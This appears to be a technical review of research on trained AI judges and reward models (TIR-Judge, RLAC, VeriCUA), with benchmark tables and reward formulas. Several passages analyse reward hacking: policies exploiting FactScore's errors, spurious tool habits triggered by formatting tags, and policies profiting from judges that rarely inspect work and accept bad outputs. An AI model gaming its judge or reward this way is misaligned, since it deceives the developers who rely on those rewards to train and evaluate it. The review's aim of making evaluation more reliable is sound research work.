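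The other examples consist of about 8,000 in maths, 6,500 in coding, 3,600 in general reasoning and 3,300 in instruction following. Some labels come from human preferences, and others from comparing answers with known solutions or running programs that test the constraints. The mixture matters because judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on other kinds of task.

Xu and colleagues trained two variants. For TIR-Judge-Distill, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged cases with Python, and the researchers kept about 10,000 attempts that reached the right verdict. The small judge learned to imitate these before reinforcement learning began. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher model but still needed the labels. It started with reinforcement learning, then attempted each training case four times. The researchers kept one correct, error-free attempt per case, preferring a short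 one or one with few tool calls. They retrained the original model on these attempts, ran reinforcement learning again and repeated the cycle. They put the cost of the 8-billion-parameter judge at about $690 for Zero and $340 for Distill.

### Prompted and trained tool use compared

The table shows how often, in per cent, each judge correctly picks the better of two answers. PPE Correctness covers maths, science, coding and instruction following. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores are for the full benchmarks, whereas the RewardAgent paper used only parts of them. RRM-32B, a text-only judge that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning, has four times as many parameters as the other judges.

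| Judge | PPE Correctness | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 65.5 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to use Python | 65.7 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| RewardAgent on Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 67.0 | 59.2 | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 73.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 72.6 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
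| RRM-32B, text only | 75.3 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 85.4 | 76.0 |

Giving the untrained 8B model access to Python had almost no effect on its PPE Correctness score and lowered its scores on the other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting alone either adds less than a point or lowers the score. That is slightly too strong, because Python raised the 4B model's accuracy by more than five points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench when it scored answers one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained 3.2 points on PPE Correctness when prompted to use tools, but lost up to 3.3 points on the other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues attribute at least some of these losses to the model sometimes making so many tool calls that it reached the turn limit without finishing.

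RewardAgent's menu lacks the right check for the maths and coding parts of RM-Bench, where it scored 58.8% and 53.9%. ArmoRM alone scores 57.5% and 53.1%, so RewardAgent seems to have fallen back on the preference score there. Qwen3-8B reached 82.9% and 61.6% on the same parts without any checks. On IFBench, where the menu contains the right check, RewardAgent beat the prompted judge by 14.5 points, and it did so without any training.

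Trained tool use did much better than either. On PPE Correctness, TIR-Judge-Zero also scored about nine points above the best trained text-only judge of similar size, and slightly above the larger RRM-32B. But its slight lead over RRM-32B came from one of the benchmark's five parts, which uses IFEval instructions with constraints that a program can test. TIR-Judge-Zero scored 80.8% on that part and RRM-32B scored 60.2%. On the other four parts, TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 74.5% and RRM-32B averaged 79.0%.

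Code helps most when a requirement involves counting or calculating. On the IFEval part, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% before training, 80.8% as TIR-Judge-Zero and 85.7% as TIR-Judge-Distill. On competition maths, TIR-Judge-Zero rose from 80.2% to 94.0%, though RRM-32B reached 94.3% without code. On graduate-level science questions, TIR-Judge-Zero gained only 1.2 points and TIR-Judge-Distill lost 3.5. Python also can't supply a missing fact. On the factual part of RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 64.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9%.

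Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution to separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The judge with Python was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is stronger evidence for the tool than the one with other groups' judges, which had different training data and base models.

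The trained judge also helped with best-of-n selection. Qwen2.5-32B attempted each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, 16 times. Taking its most common answer got 4 problems right, and letting TIR-Judge-Zero 8B choose between answers in a knockout tournament got 13 right. When a stronger reasoning model generated the answers, the judge's choices were right on 25 problems and the most common answer on 26, so the benefit disappears when the policy is usually right. Xu and colleagues haven't yet used TIR-Judge to train a policy.

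### Better scores and better checks

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a judge chooses better checks. In the letter example, a judge that only counted Os would have found that both answers passed. It would then have had to guess, and half the time the guess would have been right. If a judge runs a decisive check in a share $s$ of cases, is right with probability $h$ in those cases and with probability $b$ in the others, its accuracy is

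$$a = s\,h + (1-s)\,b$$

TIR-Judge-Zero scores 75.7% on PPE Correctness. If we assume for illustration that $h$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.65, roughly what Qwen3-8B achieves from text alone, the judge runs a decisive check in 36% of cases. That share falls to 23% if training has also improved the judge's reasoning and $b$ is now 0.70, and rises to 57% if $b$ is only 0.50. The same score is therefore compatible with very different levels of skill at choosing checks.

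Training could have raised any of the three quantities. It reduced syntax errors in the code from 4.95% with the prompted 8B model to 1.20% with TIR-Judge-Zero, so checks run more reliably, but this is separate from how the judge selects them.

The evidence for better selection is stronger for constraints that a program can test. If $b$ is still about 0.60 on the IFEval part, TIR-Judge-Distill must have run a decisive check in at least 64% of cases to score 85.7%, even if such a check always leads to the right verdict. The science scores barely changed, so they don't support the same inference.

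Xu and colleagues don't score check selection itself. RewardAgent's ideal-choice comparison comes closer, because it changes only which of the same checks run. A similar test for TIR-Judge would give the judge a program that settles each case and measure how much accuracy rises. Researchers could also replace a program's output with a false one to see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict usually stayed the same, the judge would be running code without relying on the output.

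### Needless tool calls

A reward for correct outcomes can also encourage checks that add nothing, though the evidence comes from agents that solve tasks rather than from judges. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems with Python and rewarded only the final answer. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's use of tools rose from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8.

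Zeng and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. Using a tool is worthwhile if

$$\Delta P > \frac{\lambda}{\mathcal{R}}\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta P$ is how much the tool raises the chance of a correct answer, $\Delta C$ its extra cost, $\mathcal{R}$ the reward for being correct and $\lambda$ the weight on cost (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in RewardAgent's formula). A reward for correctness alone sets $\lambda$ to zero, so any gain justifies a call, however tiny. If the gain is exactly zero, the reward doesn't favour the call, but nothing in it discourages the habit either.

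A penalty on tool calls reduced the problem. Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers and gave the full reward to correct answers with the fewest calls. Across three maths benchmarks, the 7B model's average fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model's average fell from 2.8 rounds to 1.1, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. They also report that tools lower accuracy on easy problems, but part of that drop may be a statistical artefact, because they defined easy problems as those a model solved in at least half of eight attempts without tools, then used the same attempts as the baseline.

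An agent can also learn to use a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and maths problems, which benefit from Python. In one run, they put a tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. They then added the tag to simple maths problems, where search is useless. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, but its accuracy was almost the same (83.0% and 84.4%), so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the habit.

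Similar tags that suggested coding had little effect. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's failure to improve at maths during training, which meant it never formed a reliable habit of using Python that the tags could trigger. They ran each experiment only once, on 1,000 training questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

If judges learn such associations too, a policy could influence which checks they run by how it formats its answers. RewardAgent's router is protected because it never reads the answers, but TIR-Judge reads them before deciding what to run. TIR-Judge's training limits the number of tool calls, forbids tools on some tasks and, in the Zero variant, favours attempts with few calls. These measures reduce how often it runs code, but they don't make the code more relevant.

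Yang and colleagues removed the habit by using a second language model to classify each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and deducting 0.5 for each unnecessary one. Searches on maths problems fell to almost zero without a loss of accuracy. However, their definition of an unnecessary call wouldn't suit a judge, because it includes double-checking. A second check is often wasteful when an agent can already answer correctly, but a judge may need one because its first assessment could be wrong.

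## A critic trained to find the check most likely to fail: RLAC

Unlike TIR-Judge's training, RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards the choice of check. It splits the judge's work between a critic and a validator. The critic, a language model, reads the policy's output and identifies one point where that output probably fails. The validator, an outside tool, tests that point and gives the verdict.

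Wu and colleagues designed RLAC for tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. For example, an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and nobody can list every input that a program should handle.

### One round of training

In the biography task, the policy writes ten biographies of each person. The critic, which starts from the same base model as the policy, reads each one and returns a sentence number, a claim from that sentence that it predicts is false, and a short reason. The validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence, because otherwise the critic could earn rewards by inventing errors. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia using part of FactScore, a tool that splits a text into single facts and computes the share that are correct. If the claim is false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. If it is true,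 the rewards are reversed.

For programming tasks, the critic writes a test input but not the expected output. The validator gets the expected output by running a reference program on that input. It then runs the policy's program on the same input and counts a different output or a crash as a failure. Another language model wrote the reference programs, and Wu and colleagues kept only those that passed the dataset's own tests.

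Both models learn through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs instead of group-normalised advantages. For a task $x$, each pair has an output $y^+$ that passed and an output $y^-$ that failed. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_g(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_g(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

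averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_g$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ an earlier copy of it, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the policy makes the passing output more likely, relative to the earlier copy, and the failing one less likely. The critic learns from the same formula, with checks that exposed a failure as the preferred examples and checks that were invalid or that the output passed as the rejected ones.

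Two of the paper's examples show what the critic learns. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic flagged the claim that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall. In a drawing program whose resize function erased the picture, the untrained critic tested an empty canvas, where the fault can't appear, while the trained critic tested one with filled pixels, which exposes it.

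### The two-player objective

Wu and colleagues start from a strict standard, under which an output $y$ is correct only if it meets every criterion $c$ in a set $C(x)$. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The policy should then maximise the expected value of

$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) = \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)$$

The two sides are equal because a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1. Finding the minimum by testing every criterion is impossible when the set is huge, so the critic $\pi_c$ searches for it:

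$$\max_{\pi_g} \min_{\pi_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid x, y)} \left[ R(x,y,c) \right]$$

In words, the policy learns to write outputs that pass the critic's checks, while the critic learns to choose checks that those outputs fail.

One check can stand in for all the others if the critic always finds the worst failure, because an output that passes that check must then pass every other check too. With pass-or-fail criteria, all failures are equally bad, so the critic only has to find one of them.

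In practice, the critic sometimes fails to pick the check with the lowest $R$. The average of $R$ over the checks it picks can't be lower than the minimum over all checks, so if the validator is accurate, these misses can only make outputs look better than they are.

### Three ways to score a biography

Wu and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a biography of Michael Jackson. If it contains 30 facts, three of them false, verifying every fact takes 30 validator calls and gives a score of 0.9. A reward model such as ArmoRM makes no validator calls, but a false date in a fluent sentence may not lower the score it gives. RLAC's critic picks one suspicious fact, and the validator makes one call to check it. The reward is 0 if that fact is false and 1 if it is true.

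Verifying everything takes a lot of work and can distort the score. In one example from the paper, a single sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok is split into seven "facts", most of which restate that he is a Hong Kong singer or actor, so an error about his profession would count several times. RLAC avoids this, but it gives a biography with ten false facts the same reward as one with a single false fact if the critic finds an error in both.

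In theory, RLAC's critic proposes a single check, but in the experiments it proposed four claims per biography and two tests per program, and an output had to pass all of them to count as good. Wu and colleagues found that more proposals would require more checking and leave fewer passing outputs to build pairs from.

### Accuracy and validator calls

For the biographies, Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The table gives average results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that verifies every fact.

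| Training method | Correct facts | False facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer validator calls than FactTune-FS and scored slightly higher. The reduction was smaller for four-sentence biographies (4.4 times) because they contain only about 17 facts. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, three repeated runs averaged 0.831 for RLAC and 0.793 for FactTune-FS, a gap about twice the spread between runs. RLAC also scored higher on descriptions of medical conditions (0.955 against 0.945).

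Besides calling the validator, RLAC has to run and train a second language model, the critic. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, rebuilt RLAC to compare it with their own method. They estimated that training the critic on every output would take roughly four times as much compute as training the policy, so they trained it on only a sample. RLAC saves the most where validation is slow, as with fact-checking, and the least where a check takes a fraction of a second.

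The gains on code were smaller. The average score across five families of benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. AceCoder-Rule, which runs a fixed set of tests on each program, reached 52.3 and 55.9. Wu and colleagues report that RLAC ran 97.5% fewer tests (192,000 against 7.86 million), but it trained on 2,000 problems, against about 22,000 for AceCoder-Rule. RLAC therefore ran 96 tests per problem against roughly 357, or 73% fewer. Its higher scores after training on about a tenth of the problems are arguably more impressive than the reduction in tests, since running tests takes little compute.

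### A critic that stays fixed

To test whether the critic needs training, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained only the policy. In the biography test with Qwen3-4B, FactScore was 0.825 with the frozen critic and 0.817 with the trained one, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the biographies contained fewer facts with the frozen critic, 17.8 correct and 3.8 false, compared with 21.6 correct and 4.8 false with the trained critic. The untrained policy's biographies had 19.6 correct facts and 12.1 false ones.

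Wu and colleagues conclude that the frozen critic only inflates precision, because the policy learned to state fewer facts. That is a fair objection if readers want informative biographies. But the shorter biographies are slightly better by RLAC's own objective, which requires that there be no failures. The objective rewards saying more only if completeness is one of the criteria.

The stronger evidence for training the critic is that the trained critic finds errors more often. Late in training, about 40% of the claims it picked as suspicious were false, against about 19% for the frozen critic. In the test biographies, about 18% of facts were false with either critic, so the frozen critic did hardly better than picking a fact at random, while the trained critic found errors about twice as often as random picking would. This comparison is rough because the critics' hit rates come from training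 biographies and the share of false facts comes from test ones.

The pattern was similar for code, where the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the policy reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one. That gap is only two problems, so the fall in the frozen critic's success rate is better evidence than the final score.

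### Can one passed check stand for the rest?

The trained critic's hit rate is also a direct test of the argument for a single check. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B's biographies still contained an average of three false facts, and Qwen3-4B's nearly five. If errors were spread randomly across biographies, only about 5% of Qwen3-8B's would have none. Almost every biography therefore contained an error, but the critic failed to find one in about 60% of its attempts.

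A short calculation shows how little a pass then proves. Let $f$ be the share of outputs without errors and $h$ the chance that one check finds an error in a flawed output. If the checks are independent and the validator is accurate, the chance that an output is flawless after passing $n$ checks is

$$P(\text{flawless} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-h)^n}$$

With $f = 0.05$ and $h = 0.4$, this is 8% after one check and 29% after four. The true figure after four is probably lower, because all four checks come from the same critic, which is likely to miss the same errors each time. In the Wadud biography, testing the mosque claim gives no information about the separate claim that she was a professor at the University of Durham.

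The policy still improved because training only requires passing outputs to be better, on average, than failing ones. An output with many errors fails more often because the critic has more errors to find, so over thousands of pairs the policy learns to make fewer. RLAC's results support using one selected check as a training signal, but not as proof that a particular output is correct.

Developers also can't tell from the critic's results how many faults remain. If the validator tested a random fact from each biography, the average pass rate would estimate the share of facts that are correct. But the critic looks for errors, so its checks passed only about 60% of the time when more than 80% of facts were correct. Developers can't use the pass rate to track progress either, because both the policy and the critic change between rounds.

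### When the validator is wrong

Wu and colleagues tested how much the validator matters by replacing its verdicts with random ones. FactScore fell to 0.607, just below the untrained policy's 0.619. This confirms that the critic can't train the policy without real verification, but random verdicts are an extreme case because an ordinary validator is usually right and makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly.

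Such mistakes do more harm when a critic chooses the checks. Suppose all 30 facts in a biography are true and the validator wrongly rejects each with a 3% chance, independently. Checking every fact lowers the score by 3% on average. But the validator would reject at least one fact in about 60% of such biographies ($1 - 0.97^{30}$), so a critic that had learned to find those facts would make most perfect biographies fail. The critic earns the same reward whether the claim it picks is false or is true but wrongly rejected.

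The code validator has a related weakness. Its reference programs passed the dataset's tests, but the critic learns to look for unusual inputs that those tests may not cover, and the reference programs are more likely to be wrong on such inputs. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with reference programs from GPT-4o and got almost the same average score (56.5 instead of 56.6). The result therefore doesn't depend on the reference model being from the policy's family, though this comparison would not reveal errors that both reference models share.

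On biographies, FactScore is both the validator during training and the measure in the final test. Wu and colleagues argue that the policy wasn't hacking its reward, because FactScore kept rising as the policy moved further from the base model, but the score would also rise if the policy had learned to exploit FactScore's errors. The comparison with FactTune-FS is fair, since that method also trains on FactScore, but RLAC's lead over ArmoRM may come partly from training on the test's own measure. The code results don't have this problem, because they come from separate benchmarks.

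The critic's advantage becomes inconsistent without a trustworthy validator. Ong and colleagues tried RLAC on questions that no outside source could settle, such as whether a speaker in a video is joking. They used a frozen copy of the base model as the validator and didn't tell it that a critic had selected the claim, since that might bias it towards rejection. RLAC scored higher than the base model by 1.5 points on recognising intentions, 2.3 on sentiment and 10.6 on following a user's preferences, but 1.2 points lower on humour. Having the frozen model judge the answers directly worked slightly better than RLAC on intentions and sentiment, but worse on preferences and humour.

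Ong and colleagues' own method combines many tests for which answer the evidence supports. As the number of tests rose from 1 to 12, the share of correct verdicts rose from 54% to 69% on sentiment and from 56% to 66% on humour. A frozen model wrote these tests without searching for the one most likely to fail, so the result doesn't measure RLAC's checks. But it suggests that several tests together are more accurate than one when each is only slightly better than chance.

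Later work on code still adapts tests to the policy but relies less on single checks. In *Code-A1* (2026), a test-writing model reads each program and generates a set of tests, and the reward depends on the share the program passes, which allows partial credit, unlike RLAC's reward. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues first train a model to write tests that agree with a reference solution, then train it to expose the policy's current failures. Training in that order might also help RLAC, whose biographies became slightly less accurate at first (from 0.653 to 0.641) while the critic was still proposing trivial or mistaken errors.

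## A computer-use judge trained on what to check and when to stop: VeriCUA

A computer that an agent has just used is harder to check than a biography or a program, which a validator can check many times without changing it. The evidence may be in a saved file or deep in a settings menu, and the several clicks needed to find it can alter it. VeriCUA, by Wang and colleagues, trains a judge for these conditions. The judge learns both which checks to request and when to stop, whereas TIR-Judge's training left little to learn about stopping.

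Three earlier interactive judges used prompted models that had not been trained to choose checks. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has one model write a short inspection task and another carry it out. For example, if a phone agent had to take two photos, the inspection task is to look for new photos in the gallery. VAGEN, from *Agentic Reward Modeling: Verifying GUI Agent via Progressive Trajectory-Grounded Interaction* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), begins with the checks that take the least work. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then opens earlier screenshots, and uses the computer itself only if it still can't tell whether the task was done. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the conditions that a finished task must meet and verify each one by reading files and settings or by clicking.

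### The Judge and the Probe

VeriCUA divides the work between two models, a Judge and a Probe. The Judge reads the task, the agent's list of actions and the most recent screenshots. It writes three to five checks, each a condition that must hold if the task succeeded, and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if all checks are satisfied, failure if any is violated, and uncertain otherwise. If the verdict is uncertain, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe.

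The Probe is a computer-use agent with fixed weights. In each round, it has up to 15 steps to find evidence and is instructed not to change anything. It then returns an updated status for each check, with supporting screenshots. The Judge can request at most two rounds.

In one of the paper's examples, a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the Judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained Judge asked for a slide with missing notes, and the Probe found one, which was enough to fail the task. This shortcut only works on failures, because if every slide had notes, the Probe would have to look at all of them under either check.

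In another example, the agent had to disable Presenter Console, a screen for speakers in a presentation program. When the check stated only this condition, the Probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting. The trained Judge's check also gave the menu path, and the Probe reached the setting in two steps.

The Judge writes its checks only once, before the Probe has looked at anything. Later calls update the statuses but can't add a check, so if the Probe finds a fault that no check covers, the procedure can't follow it up. The prompt also instructs the Judge to accept the Probe's statuses unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them. VeriCUA therefore trains check selection and stopping much more than the weighing of evidence.

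### One attempt per final state

TIR-Judge learned by attempting each case eight times and comparing the results. Wang and colleagues argue that a computer-use judge can't do this, because each final state allows only one attempt. Replaying the agent's actions may produce a different state, states with identical screenshots can have different unsaved edits, and the Probe's own clicks change the state for any later attempt. They therefore normalise the rewards across a batch of different final states instead of across several attempts at the same one. This adds noise, because an easy case tends to give the Judge a positive advantage regardless of how well it chose its checks.

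Other researchers have worked around the constraint. Dai and colleagues replay an agent's actions on several phone emulators and inspect the copies in parallel. Cui and colleagues run several inspections in a row on one machine by telling the judge only to read. Shi and colleagues replayed 327 recorded attempts three times each and discarded only 6 as unstable. But in their main test, which replayed the same 321 recordings for every judge, the number of successful final states ranged from 152 to 171 depending on which judge had inspected them. Shi and colleagues list network variability, imperfect replay and the judges' own actions as possible causes. Repeated attempts are therefore feasible for most final states, but some would compare verdicts on states that are no longer the same.

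Training has two stages. The Judge first imitates about 1,270 examples in which a larger model, Kimi K2.6, reached the right verdict. It then learns by reinforcement on 280 tasks from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with programs that test the outcome. The program records the outcome before the Probe touches anything, so a clumsy inspection can't change the label. The rewards are:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
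|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Wang and colleagues chose these values so that the Judge would use the Probe when a verdict from screenshots alone was likely to be wrong. The exact threshold follows from the table. Let $p$ be the chance that the Judge is right without the Probe and $q$ the chance that it is right with it, and assume that it always reaches a verdict. The expected rewards are

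$$1.0p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

so using the Probe pays only if $q > 1.7p - 0.4$. If the Probe always settles the matter ($q = 1$), the Judge should use it only when $p$ is below 0.82. If $q$ is 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.76. The schedule thus trains the Judge to accept a risk of error of up to 18% even when a look would remove it. That may be a sensible saving in an evaluation, but when the judge is supplying rewards, each of those errors trains the policy. The schedule also penalises false positives and false negatives equally.

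### Agreement on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 414 attempts at OSWorld tasks, 100 at phone tasks from MobileWorld and 100 at web tasks from WebArena-Verified. Five agents made the attempts, and each benchmark's own program supplied the reference verdicts. Every judge gave four verdicts per attempt, each on a fresh replay, and the researchers used only attempts whose outcome was the same in six replays. The table shows each judge's percentage agreement with the reference. All the judges in the table used the same procedure and, within each benchmark, the same Probe.

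| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| 4B model, prompted | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| 4B model, trained | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |
| 2B model, prompted | 66.49 | 65.00 | 55.00 | 62.16 |
| 2B model, trained | 77.84 | 72.50 | 62.00 | 70.78 |
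| 1B model, prompted | 52.29 | 58.75 | 40.50 | 50.51 |
| 1B model, trained | 77.11 | 75.50 | 62.25 | 71.62 |

Training improved every model on every benchmark, including the two not used in training, but the transfer was uneven. The 4B model gained 8.27 points on OSWorld, 4.00 on MobileWorld and 1.25 on WebArena-Verified, where the gain amounts to 5 verdicts out of 400. The best judge on web tasks is still only 62.75% accurate, which is not much better than a coin toss, and a policy trained on its verdicts would receive a wrong reward more than a third of the time.

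Some of the OSWorld gain may come from familiarity with particular tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the test attempts separate from the training attempts, but the same tasks could still appear in both. A Judge trained on the Presenter Console task, for instance, could have learned where the setting is. The 1B model's large gains probably also come partly from learning to give a usable answer at all, since it scored 40.5% on web tasks before training, which is worse than guessing between success and failure.

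### Strategy against scale

Wang and colleagues conclude that the verification strategy matters more than the size of the model, because prompted judges from the 4B model to GPT-5.4 all average between 68% and 70%. That plateau depends on giving each benchmark equal weight, although OSWorld supplied 414 of the 614 attempts. If every attempt counts equally, the prompted 4B model scores 71.7%, Kimi K2.6 72.8% and GPT-5.4 75.2%, against 78.1% for the trained 4B model. On OSWorld alone, prompted judges improve steadily with size, and GPT-5.4 got only 2 fewer verdicts right than the trained 4B model, out of 1,656. GPT-5.4's equal-weight average is low mainly because of MobileWorld, where it scored below the prompted 2B model.

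The paper also reports that worked examples in the prompt hardly helped the larger models. But each prompt contained only two examples, which showed how to phrase a list of checks and included no verdicts or evidence, so they could not have taught a model when to stop.

The trained judges provide better evidence for the claim. The 1B, 2B and 4B models were up to 19 points apart on average before training and about 3 points apart afterwards. Nobody trained a large judge the same way, so the results support the narrower conclusion that training can make a small judge as good as a much larger prompted one.

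A judge's performance also depends on its tools. Without training, the Interactive Reward Agent scored 85.0% on its own desktop benchmark with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 85.4% with GPT-5.4 and 86.9% with GPT-5.5. These judges could read files and run commands. When Shi and colleagues restricted them to clicking through the interface, both GPT models still did better than with screenshots alone, but Qwen3.6 rejected much more good work, probably because it assumed the task had failed when it couldn't find evidence of success. VeriCUA's Probe can only click, type and scroll, so its Judge may have partly learned to work around that limit. A judge that could read the Presenter Console setting from a configuration file wouldn't need to know the menu path.

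### Did it learn to choose better checks?

Higher agreement could come from better checks, better decisions about when to stop, or better reading of screenshots. Several results from Wang and colleagues help distinguish these explanations.

With the Probe switched off, the trained 4B Judge agreed with the reference on 74.09% of OSWorld attempts. With up to two rounds of probing, it reached 82.00%, and most of the gain came from the first round. The difference probably overstates the value of the evidence somewhat, because the Judge may answer "uncertain" when it can't use the Probe, and that answer never matches the reference. A Judge trained to work without a Probe would guess and sometimes be right.

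Imitating Kimi K2.6's successful examples raised agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, more than two-thirds of the total gain. Reinforcement learning from single attempts, the paper's main technical idea, added the other 2.59 points, mainly in cases where the Judge used the Probe. Those points are equivalent to about 11 of the 414 attempts. The reported 95% interval for the final score, 80.1% to 83.8%, appears to treat the four verdicts on each attempt as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

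The most direct evidence on check selection comes from 33 OSWorld cases in which the recording left out the decisive evidence but the Probe could still reach it. With the trained 4B Judge, 61.9% of the Probe's actions went towards relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% with prompted GPT-5.4 as the Judge. The trained Judge also led to less aimless scrolling and waiting (5.5% of actions, compared with 16.2%) and fewer dead ends (21.7%, compared with 25.4%). Because both Judges used the same Probe, the difference must come from the checks they wrote.

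This comparison comes closer to measuring check selection than anything in the TIR-Judge experiments, but it leaves out the untrained 4B model, which would show how much of the difference is due to training. The two judges also have almost the same agreement on OSWorld as a whole, so the better-chosen checks seem to have saved effort there rather than produced more correct verdicts. The trained Judge used 56.9% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples. Changing the Probe's size hardly affected agreement, which stayed between 82.00% and 82.73% with Probes of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

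### Training a policy with the Judge

Wang and colleagues then froze the Judge and used its verdicts to train a 4B computer-use agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve one application. They tested the agent on those tasks and on 74 others that combine several applications, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The number of solved tasks rose from 123 (43.93%) to 132 (47.14%), including a rise from 13 to 17 on the 74 tasks not used in training. The agent solved 128 tasks when trained with the prompted 4B Judge and 127 when trained with ZeroGUI, a judge that sees only screenshots.

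The trained Judge's advantage over the prompted one is thus four tasks, based on a single training run with each. The comparison also lacks a policy trained with rewards from the benchmark's own programs, which would show how much the Judge's errors reduce the policy's success. Shi and colleagues did make that comparison for the Interactive Reward Agent. Their policy succeeded on 34.0% of OSWorld tasks when the agent supplied the rewards and on 34.9% when the programs did, so an interactive judge can come close to the programs as a source of rewards.

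VeriCUA's Judge rarely checked anything beyond the recording during policy training. Wang and colleagues logged every Judge decision and report a "Probe attempt rate" of 4.28%, compared with 5.70% for the prompted Judge. They don't define the denominator, which could be the policy's attempts or the calls to the Judge (up to three per attempt). If it is calls, the Judge requested the Probe on at most 4.5% of attempts. Either way, more than 95% of the rewards were based only on screenshots and the list of actions. The rate must have been higher in the OSWorld test, at roughly 8% or more, because access to the Probe changed agreement by 7.9 points.

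This low rate is close to what the reward schedule encourages. The Judge agreed with the programs on 81.4% of the policy's attempts. At that accuracy, by the formula above, using the Probe raises the expected reward only if it leads to the right verdict more than 98% of the time. The Judge should use the Probe on attempts where it is less certain than average.

### Could a policy profit from a judge that seldom looks?

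False positives are the danger, but the paper gives only the false-negative rate, which fell from 10.0% with the prompted Judge to 4.6% with the trained one. Its other figures still imply a minimum for false positives. The trained Judge disagreed with the programs on 18.6% of attempts. False negatives can account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that disagreement, and unresolved verdicts for at most 0.4, so the Judge accepted work that the programs had rejected in at least 13.6% of all attempts. It requested the Probe in at most 4.5% of attempts, so it must have accepted most of this work without requesting it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 10.3% for the prompted Judge. Training clearly reduced the rejection of good work, but these figures don't show that it reduced the acceptance of bad work.

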